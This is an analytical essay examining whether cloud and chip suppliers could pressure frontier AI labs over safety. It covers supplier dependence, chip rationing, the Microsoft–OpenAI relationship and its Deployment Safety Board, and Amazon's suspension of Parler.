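Suppliers work to win contracts of this size, most visibly by investing in the labs. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised at the same time to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon had already invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors. In April 2026 it put in $5 billion more, offered up to another $20 billion, and received a ten-year spending commitment in return, as The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports. Amazon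 thus risked at most $25 billion of new money to secure at least $110 billion in revenue, though it must also build and run the data centres.

Less is known about discounts, because the companies keep their rates secret. Anthropic has said that short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year commitments, which implies that suppliers charge a lab less if it signs for longer. In return, the supplier gets a contract it can show to lenders.

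Suppliers also build to a lab's requirements. By mid-2026, Anthropic had agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five gigawatts using Google's chips, according to an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund with a stake in Anthropic. Five gigawatts is about sixteen times the power of Colossus 1. Oracle has nearly finished a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and is preparing another of about a gigawatt, called Shackelford.

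This competition limits what any one supplier can demand. If a cloud company asked for a say over model releases, the lab could choose a competitor that asked only for money. OpenAI has had more choice since April 2026, when its revised agreement with Microsoft allowed it to work with Amazon's cloud. The suppliers could avoid undercutting one another if they agreed on the same safety terms, though that might raise antitrust problems, or if a law imposed those terms on all of them.

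Once a supplier has borrowed money and built several gigawatts of capacity for a lab, neither side can easily leave. A supplier that wanted influence over safety would do best to write that into the original contract, but that is also when it is trying hardest to win the customer.

### Whether a dependent supplier could still refuse

A supplier that depends on a lab may still refuse it. The more it depends on the lab, the more it loses by carrying out a threat, but it will compare that loss with what it would lose by doing nothing, and some suppliers can easily bear the loss from refusing.

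If a site stood empty for two months after a lab left, as the earlier illustration assumed, Microsoft would lose about $6.7 billion by cutting off OpenAI, or 7% of one quarter's revenue. This estimate treats everything OpenAI pays as rent. Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion of cash in the September quarter, so the loss would hardly endanger it. SpaceX would lose about $3.3 billion at the third-quarter rate if it cut off Anthropic, or 23% of one quarter's revenue. That would hurt much more, especially as SpaceX had only just reported its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). But SpaceX would probably survive, because it also has its satellite and rocket businesses.

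Two months may be pessimistic while chips are scarce. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that demand for its AI computing was still growing faster than supply. Microsoft rents chips from other companies because it does not have enough of its own, and Sean notes that some of these were arriving late, so Microsoft presumably has customers waiting who could use OpenAI's machines. CoreWeave's experience also suggests that a supplier can quickly come to depend less on its largest customer. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's largest customer provided 67% of its revenue. A year later, its largest customer, perhaps a different company, provided 30%, and total revenue had more than doubled.

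The scarcity of computing power could end, though, possibly just when a supplier most wanted to refuse service to a lab. If a lab had done something alarming enough to justify a cutoff, regulators might be restricting other labs too, or frightened businesses might be using less AI. The supplier would then have to find a new customer while demand was falling.

Debt makes this risk much worse. Aesop Academy reports that Oracle planned to spend about $70 billion of its own money on construction and equipment in its 2027 fiscal year, and to raise about $40 billion of that from new borrowing and share sales. In November 2026 the company said it had all the funding it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Investors provided that money expecting OpenAI to pay rent. If Oracle cut OpenAI off, it would still owe the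 interest, and it would have a site in Texas that few other companies are large enough to fill.

CoreWeave is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Moadel points out that its interest payments are due now, while its contracted revenue will arrive over several years. Elon Musk has written that lenders have almost stopped lending to companies that earn nearly all their money from AI data centres. He was promoting SpaceX as a safer alternative, so he may have exaggerated. Even if he did, a supplier that needs to borrow again next year has good reason not to appear willing to drop its largest customer.

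Other companies can also have a financial stake in the same contract. The financing company that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to capefearadvisors. If a landlord shut Anthropic out of a building that housed those chips, and Anthropic stopped paying rent on them, Broadcom might have to pay. It would then have a strong reason to oppose the landlord's decision.

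One analyst's assessment fits this division between large clouds and companies that mainly rent out compute. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein sees limited near-term risk to the large clouds from their OpenAI contracts. He thinks companies focused on compute would be more exposed if supply shortages eased, because they rely on expensive financing and on continued demand for the capacity they lease out. Moerdler was assessing the risk to investors, so he had no reason to consider whether a supplier might refuse a lab on principle. But a supplier that could withstand losing OpenAI's business could also withstand the loss if it ended the relationship itself.

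The large clouds have more to lose as shareholders. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, a stake that CentrumXP values at $135 billion. If a cutoff reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion on paper, twice what it would lose from two months of empty machines. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so each percentage point that Amazon or Google owned was worth nearly $10 billion. These companies can easily do without a lab's rent for a few months, but a cutoff would also reduce the value of their investments.

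Dependence can also give a supplier a financial reason to want a lab to be careful. If OpenAI released something so harmful that a government shut the company down, Oracle could lose nearly half of its backlog. Oracle's executives might well raise concerns in private, but they would find it much harder to threaten a cutoff, because a cutoff would cause the loss they were trying to prevent.

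## How scarce chips are shared out, and whether that steers labs

When customers want more chips than a supplier has, some of them must wait, and the supplier can hurt a lab by making it wait longer, without refusing anything or giving a reason. Suppliers do ration chips, and the shortage of 2026 cost Anthropic a lot of money. It is much harder to show that a supplier has rationed chips according to how safely a lab behaves.

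### Who gets the next chip

A large lab usually reserves a block of capacity years ahead, and the supplier cannot easily give those chips to anyone else. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that some of its largest customers' contracts cover the chips' entire useful life. It also said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, a little more than the $250 billion promise alone would explain. So a supplier can mostly choose only who gets newly arriving chips, and it can slow a lab's growth more easily than it can reduce the lab's existing capacity.

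On the same call, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company allocates new chips first to its own products, mainly the office assistant M365 Copilot and the programming tool GitHub Copilot, and then to its researchers. Azure, the cloud business that serves outside customers, including the labs, gets the remainder. Azure's revenue had grown 39% over the year, and Hood said growth would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

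In April, Microsoft (2026) expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of the year, and Hood said the tension between its own products and Azure would persist. She did not explain how Azure ranks its customers. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, pointed out that Microsoft gave no new figure in July for the split between its own products and large customers such as OpenAI. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", which fairly describes what Microsoft says it does.

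Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that by October the company was describing its chips as a single pool that it moves to the most valuable use. When its engineers freed some capacity that quarter, Microsoft gave much of it to Foundry, the service through which businesses use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said he wanted a broad base of business customers and did not regard four customers buying a lot of capacity as a real business. Microsoft might sell to large customers "as long as the pricing is right". It can be selective because, as it had said in July, nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier labs.

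SpaceX has been more willing to give up chips it might have used itself. When it published its prospectus in May, it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, but it had already rented part of that site to Anthropic too, as the passage quoted by Willison (2026) shows.

Less is public about how chip makers choose between buyers. In one clear case, Cerebras agreed with OpenAI not to sell certain products to OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI, the customer, set that priority, apparently for commercial reasons. A chip maker that put a lab last could hurt it more than a cloud company could, because the lab might need the same chips wherever it rented.

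### Late delivery as a quiet form of pressure

Even a lab with priority access has to wait for its chips. When Anthropic (2026) announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom in April 2026, it expected the first chips in 2027.

Chips can also arrive late for reasons unrelated to the lab. Microsoft said in October that some of the capacity it was renting from other companies had been delayed until the first half of 2027. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that if suppliers cannot get financing, contracted capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to Cape Fear Advisors. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Because delays can have so many innocent causes, a lab would struggle to prove that a supplier had delayed its chips on purpose.

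A deliberate delay could cost a lab as much as a cutoff. Take the earlier illustration, in which a lab rents $1.25 billion of compute a month and earns two dollars from each dollar of it. If the supplier delivers that block three months late, and customers are waiting to use it, the lab loses:

*($2.5 billion − $1.25 billion) × 3 months = $3.75 billion*

That is the same loss as in the cutoff. The supplier also loses three months' rent, since Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as capacity arrives. But a supplier that uses the chips for its own products in the meantime may lose very little.

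Delay is a poor way to change a lab's conduct, though, because it works only if the lab knows what the supplier wants. A lab that gets its chips late and hears only about construction problems has no reason to postpone a model and will look for another supplier. If the supplier says what it wants, it is making an ordinary threat, which the lab can publicise or challenge in court.

### What the shortage cost Anthropic

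Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year. According to Axios, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that they had grown at an eightyfold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. That is about threefold growth in a quarter, compared with about 1.8-fold at the planned rate, so if the plan assumed steady growth, Anthropic ended March with roughly 1.7 times the demand it had prepared for. It limited how much customers could use its models, which frustrated them, and took Colossus 1, which SpaceX could hand over within the month.

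The shortage also made Anthropic less selective about which data centres it used. xAI, which owned Colossus 1 before SpaceX bought xAI, at first ran gas turbines there without air pollution permits or pollution controls. It did this by classing the turbines as temporary. Willison quotes Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centres against critics, as saying he would not run his computing there.

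In the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% from the previous quarter, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue rose 47%, to $17.0 billion. The company therefore spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. Just over half of the compute spending went to the more expensive short-term capacity.

Over the same period, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that the company blamed the loss primarily on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The donation charges exceed the total change of about $1.5 billion, so the loss overstates the cost of the shortage.

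A better guide is Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the short-term compute. Four percentage points of $17.0 billion is about $700 million. Even this figure is approximate, because some of the extra compute may have gone to research that hasn't yet produced revenue. Revenue growth also slowed that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but the published figures don't show whether a lack of chips contributed.

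Scarcity clearly gave suppliers leverage over price. It also affected what Anthropic could offer its customers, and when. A lab in that position might also have accepted a safety condition if a supplier had offered faster delivery in return.

### Whether safety has ever decided who gets chips

Convincing evidence of steering would be a supplier turning away a reckless lab that could pay, or giving a careful lab chips that another customer would have paid more for. Musk's account of leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic comes closest. He wrote that after meeting with Anthropic's senior staff about Claude, he "was ok leasing Colossus 1". He then said that, as a general policy, SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity".

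If the account is accurate, a supplier's owner looked at a lab's approach to safety before renting to it, and might have refused. But the sentence about being "ok" with the lease also gives a second reason, that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Constantin reports that SpaceX had also had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok. Axios adds that Musk's AI business was reportedly using only 11% of its chips' potential, and that the lease would spare SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down before it went public. Renting to Anthropic also helped OpenAI's main competitor at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI.

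Those motives would probably have been enough without any vetting. Musk held the meetings only the week before the announcement, when negotiations over a deal this large were presumably well advanced. In his posts, he mentions no standard that Anthropic had to meet and nothing it changed to get the chips. Because Musk stood to earn $1.25 billion a month from the deal, his approval is weak evidence that safety decided the matter. Rejecting a customer and leaving the chips idle would have been much stronger evidence.

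Musk may still have meant it. He had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, so he might well have wanted reassurance before doing business with it. SpaceX could also apply the same policy more strictly to its next tenant, and the policy is vague enough to justify turning away a company just because Musk dislikes it.

Other suppliers may have privately considered a lab's safety record. This would be very hard to detect, since a lab that received fewer chips because its supplier distrusted it would look much like one that had been outbid. When Hood and Nadella explained Microsoft's choices to investors, they talked about product growth, research and price. Investors were asking about returns, so Hood and Nadella's answers don't rule out other considerations, but they show what Microsoft has to justify to its shareholders.

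Rationing chips by price may even put cautious labs at a disadvantage. The lab that can pay most is usually the one with the fastest-growing revenue, and a lab that holds back a model for testing has less money to bid. A shortage can also slow down a reckless lab, but the lab decides what to cut, and it might cut safety research before service to paying customers.

### Several suppliers, several kinds of chip

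Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Engineers usually have to rework software written for one kind of chip before it runs well on another, so a lab that has used only one kind cannot switch quickly. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, now also buys from several suppliers.

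Suppose a lab rents equal amounts of compute from four suppliers and uses 80% of it for research, roughly Anthropic's balance in the first half of 2026. If one supplier withholds its quarter, the lab can move its customers to the other three and take the whole loss out of research, which falls from 80% of the original compute to 55%. Losing nearly a third of its research compute would hurt in a close race, but the lab keeps its revenue while it looks for more chips. If it had rented everything from that one supplier, it would have had to shut down.

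Having several suppliers also weakens subtler pressure on a lab. If its Google chips are late, it can shift work to its Amazon chips, and it can use each company's offer to negotiate a better price from the other on the next contract.

This protection is limited in a shortage, because the other suppliers may have nothing to spare. The lab can then rearrange the chips it has but can't replace the missing ones. Chips from different designers can also share a bottleneck, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. The lab's best option may be to outbid another buyer. Frontier labs were still using less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though OpenAI's and Anthropic's share may grow quickly.

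Counting suppliers can also make a lab look less dependent than it is. Cape Fear Advisors found eighteen ties between Anthropic and the companies that supply it, invest in it or house its machines, including a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai. Yet SpaceX alone appears to have received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, and Anthropic would have found it very hard to replace SpaceX that summer. The known terms SpaceX obtained concern money and notice, apart from the right Musk says he has to reclaim the chips.

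## Microsoft and OpenAI, the closest case

For about five years from 2019, OpenAI's contracts required it to rent computing power only from Microsoft, which was also its largest investor. If renting compute ever gave a supplier power over a frontier lab, that power should be visible in this relationship.

The relationship is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the lab, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and made years of private emails and texts public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautions that many are exhibits chosen to support Musk's claims. His lawyers had little reason to include an email in which Microsoft urged caution, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that Microsoft never did.

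### Winning the customer, 2015 to 2018

Amazon supplied OpenAI first, selling it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft instead. He told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return. OpenAI thus left a supplier that had asked for something besides money, and a say over safety would have been a much bigger request than marketing.

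In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, known as GPUs, to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided this would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google. By January 2018 Microsoft was struggling to find an internal sponsor for a larger deal. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

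OpenAI was then a nonprofit that paid Microsoft little, so Microsoft feared bad publicity more than lost revenue. It could easily have afforded to refuse OpenAI, and it did so in the Dota case. But Microsoft had almost no leverage, because OpenAI could get the same chips elsewhere.

### What Microsoft got for its investment

That changed in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing and a licence to sell products based on its technology. Scott had told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models.

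Microsoft also gained a say in how OpenAI was run. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that investors had to approve, including any merger, dissolution or change to the company's structure. Voting power depended on how much each investor had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so it had an effective veto.

This veto conflicted with one of OpenAI's safety promises. Under the "merge-and-assist" clause in its charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human can, and would help it instead. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had made preserving that clause his top safety demand for the Microsoft deal. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers, according to a New Yorker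 investigation quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman doesn't remember their argument about it. OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging, so the damage may have been smaller than Amodei thought. Still, the provision let Microsoft obstruct a safety measure, while no published term gave it the power to demand one.

Exclusivity made it very hard for OpenAI to rent computing power elsewhere. When Microsoft announced a further investment in January 2023, it said Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services" (Microsoft, 2023). (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) Much of the investment also came as computing instead of cash. A source told TechCrunch (2025) that, as late as 2025, credits from Microsoft covered most of OpenAI's training spending. OpenAI presumably couldn't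 spend those credits at Amazon.

Microsoft also knew far more about OpenAI than a supplier can learn from chip-hours and electricity readings. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports from the trial that Microsoft's licence gave it access to the models and that it obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside the lab.

The more Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the more it stood to lose from a break. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce chips from its own AI teams and took on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In April 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profit.

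Although no published term let Microsoft suspend OpenAI's service over safety, its power to decide whether to invest again affected what the lab did. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people there mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott required that much before they would justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation.

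This is the clearest documented case of a supplier changing a frontier lab's conduct. Microsoft controlled something OpenAI needed and set a condition that pushed OpenAI to sell more and sell sooner, and OpenAI complied. But Murati was recording only what Altman said Microsoft wanted, and a chief executive may find it convenient to blame an investor for an unpopular target.

### The Deployment Safety Board

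Microsoft did have a formal role in safety. In a document published in October 2023 for the British government's AI summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before its use in a product. Staff prepared records for the board that covered the risks they had found, how they had dealt with them, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately. The companies set up the joint process in 2021, before any law required it, and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

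A supplier with a seat on such a board could learn what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which it could not learn by measuring the machines. But the review applied to releases, so it gave Microsoft no obvious say over whether OpenAI trained a model or how OpenAI used one internally.

In its description of the board, Microsoft doesn't name the members or say how many each company appointed, what happened when they disagreed, or whether the board could forbid a release. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether either company could have used the board to stop the other's releases.

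Microsoft skipped the review in the best-known breach of the process. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in 2022, without the safety board's approval, Microsoft had quietly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an unreleased GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

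A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but he corrected himself after the article appeared (Roose 2024, updated version). He said that Bing had "mixed in results from an early version of the model" that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had reviewed and approved the test only afterwards. Microsoft has therefore admitted that the board did not review the test beforehand, while the account of the board's inaction comes from Kokotajlo.

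The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The episode also reflects poorly on OpenAI's leaders. Tasha McCauley, a member of the nonprofit board that controlled the lab, heard about "the breach" from an employee who pulled her aside after a meeting. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings, the New Yorker reported.

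The test was small, and no serious harm from it has come to light. It still shows a weakness in relying on a supplier as a check. Microsoft had a licence to the model and owned the machines, so it could presumably start the test without OpenAI's help. It also had a reason to hurry, because it hoped to use the model to compete with Google in search.

### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Despite its access to the lab, Microsoft learned of the decision only when Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

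People still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's firing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had prepared a report that accused Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The Bing test in India was also among the warning signs that led to the firing, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. But OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the day after the firing that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Whatever its reasons, the board was responsible for putting OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors.

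Microsoft seemed to be in a strong position to press the board. On 18 November, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that most of the money had not yet arrived and that a significant portion would come as cloud computing, in instalments. Albergotti concluded that this gave Microsoft "significant leverage". OpenAI had no other major cloud supplier. If the relationship broke down, Microsoft's licence would also let it keep running OpenAI's existing models, so its products would still work for a while.

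However, GeekWire's account of the exhibits contains no threat to withhold computing or money, and Microsoft's public statements were reassuring. On the day of the firing, Nadella (2023) wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and to "Mira and the team". A threat made by phone would not appear in either source. The board could also have worked out what Microsoft might withhold without being told.

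Microsoft openly offered OpenAI's staff somewhere else to work. On the Saturday, its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. On the Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft with the resources they needed. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of the staff, and hundreds said they would go. Nadella later confirmed Microsoft's estimate that taking on OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion.

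The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Sutskever, who had voted for both decisions, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

In terms of the earlier inequalities, the board stood to lose most of the company if it held out. Carrying out the plan would have cost Microsoft about $25 billion, but Nadella testified that "the worst outcome" was for the staff to leave for a competitor. If he was right, doing nothing could have cost Microsoft even more, so the offer was believable.

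Owning compute helped Microsoft, because few other companies could have given hundreds of researchers enough chips to continue their work. It is hard to say how much difference the offer made. Before Microsoft announced anything, many employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign, and they might have followed Altman to a new start-up or another lab.

Microsoft then helped choose the new board. Altman texted its executives on 21 November to ask about candidates, in a thread that GeekWire describes with most of the names restored. Nadella turned down Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's own suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted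 directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought appointing the economist Larry Summers to OpenAI's board was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella pointed out in court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his advice.

Nadella had told Bloomberg the day before that "surprises are bad" and that he would want changes to OpenAI's governance, as Jones (2023) reports in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*. Microsoft pushed for and got an observer seat on the new board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in OpenAI's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

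### How OpenAI got other suppliers

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in stages, which the companies' own statements set out.

| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Microsoft invests further billions |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft turns down the new capacity first | Microsoft lets OpenAI build capacity of its own |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | OpenAI promises to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
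| April 2026 | Anywhere | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud |

The January 2025 arrangement gave Microsoft a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the chance to provide any new capacity before turning to another supplier. In its statement of 21 January, Microsoft (2025) also wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. So Microsoft had held some control over whether OpenAI could provide its own compute.

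The October 2025 deal is a good test of what Microsoft wanted, because OpenAI badly needed its consent. OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a social purpose as well as profit. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year, and Microsoft's veto from 2019 gave it a clear legal right to block the change. Microsoft also knew OpenAI's business well and could have kept the existing arrangement if the talks failed.

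Microsoft and OpenAI bargained over what OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bankers valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, and OpenAI's bankers at $353 billion. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, according to the joint statement Microsoft (2025) published on 28 October. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal.

A few of the published terms concern safety. Microsoft's licence now covers models created after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and an independent panel must confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel protects Microsoft's financial interests as much as safety, because under the old terms OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. The agreement also sets limits based on computing power, but they apply to models that Microsoft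 might build with OpenAI's technology. The published terms give Microsoft no say over how OpenAI tests or releases its own models.

Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote afterwards that the company had relied on one provider three years earlier and that using several gave it "resilience" and "compute certainty". Growth may explain most of this change, because OpenAI had outgrown what Microsoft could provide. The Information reported that OpenAI had budgeted $450 billion for servers through 2030 and planned to spend more of it with Microsoft's rivals, primarily Oracle, than with Microsoft. The change also seems to fit Emerson's theory, which would predict that a customer reduces its dependence, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI left because it feared a refusal on safety grounds.

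Microsoft kept some control over sales for a few months longer. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in early 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure would still host every "stateless" request to OpenAI's models (one handled without memory of earlier requests), even if it came through Amazon. In April they dropped the restriction. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft published, OpenAI's products normally appear on Azure first, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap that is reportedly $38 billion.

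Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, so losing it would still hurt the lab badly. But OpenAI could now keep part of its business running on machines from Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon while it looked for more.

### Commercial influence and a formal safety role

The record suggests that Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI and used it for commercial ends. It pressed for revenue, screened candidates for OpenAI's board for ties to Microsoft's competitors, and traded its veto for shares and a longer licence. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders. In January 2023, Smith told Microsoft's board to expect $92 billion back on a total investment of $13 billion. A supplier with that much at stake in a lab's growth would need a strong reason to slow the lab down.

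Most of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from its investment and licence, not from renting out servers. The 2019 investment gave it a veto, and the licence gave it most of its knowledge of the models. Exclusive supply made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, but a cloud company with the same chips and no shares would have had much less say. A lab that moved into its own data centres would still be subject to an investor's veto.

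The Deployment Safety Board is the best evidence for a more hopeful view. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, though no law required it, that Microsoft would help review OpenAI's most capable models before release. This answers the objection that no lab would let a supplier so close. The review may also have improved models in ways outsiders never saw, since engineers who expect an inspection often fix problems beforehand. Kokotajlo's impression was that the review rarely slowed anything down, but he was a critic who had left OpenAI in protest, and a review can be useful without causing delays.

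The Deployment Safety Board is not known to have ever stopped a release against either company's wishes, which weakens it as a precedent. Both companies made money when a model came out, so neither was well placed to hold the other back. Another supplier could improve on the design by adding independent members and requiring their approval, under the supply contract, before any model is sold from its machines. The lab would have to agree to this, and since 2025 OpenAI has been able to use a supplier that doesn't ask for such terms. The board does not appear in the announcements of the new terms between Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026.

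## When cloud companies did cut customers off

Cloud companies have suspended service over customers' conduct, though Microsoft is not known to have ever suspended OpenAI's. In the two best-documented cases, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in September 2025. Neither customer was an AI lab, but the cases show what led the supplier to act and how much losing service hurt the customer.

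### Parler, January 2021

Parler presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It signed up for Amazon's cloud in June 2018, about a month after its founding, and by January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts.

Around the November 2020 presidential election, Amazon began receiving reports that Parler was leaving up posts that incited violence. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) sets out the two companies' different accounts of what followed. Amazon said it had raised the problem repeatedly over several weeks without getting an adequate answer. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said Amazon had seemed willing to work with Parler on moderation and wanted more of its business. If Matze described the tone correctly, Parler had little reason to think Amazon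 would cut it off.

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. After Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, many of their users moved to Parler, which developed a backlog of about 26,000 posts that it admitted might have encouraged violence. Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores before Amazon acted, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler?* That stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

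On 9 January Amazon emailed Parler to say that Parler had no effective way of complying with the terms of service and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Amazon said it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight on 10 January, and the site went offline overnight.

Parler sued the next morning and asked the court to order Amazon to restore its service. It pointed to a clause that gave a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before Amazon could end the agreement. But the next clause let Amazon end the agreement immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, which it did whenever the customer was in breach. The acceptable use policy banned content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable", and Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts fitted that description.

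Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the order on 21 January. She found that Parler was unlikely to win on any of its claims, though she did not dismiss them. Parler had said that the suspension threatened it with "extinction", but it had admitted that money could make up for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an emergency order. Rothstein also rejected the idea that forcing Amazon to host incitement to violence would serve the public interest.

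A judge might reason the same way if a supplier had good evidence that a lab was dangerous. But Parler's admissions made its case easy to decide. A lab would presumably deny breaking its contract, and it may have negotiated away the clauses that Amazon relied on.

Parler also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to destroy a competitor. Rothstein found no evidence of this, and Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. A lab could make a more plausible accusation against Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because all three sell AI that competes with its own. But under the law Parler invoked, the lab would still have to show that two companies had agreed to act against it.

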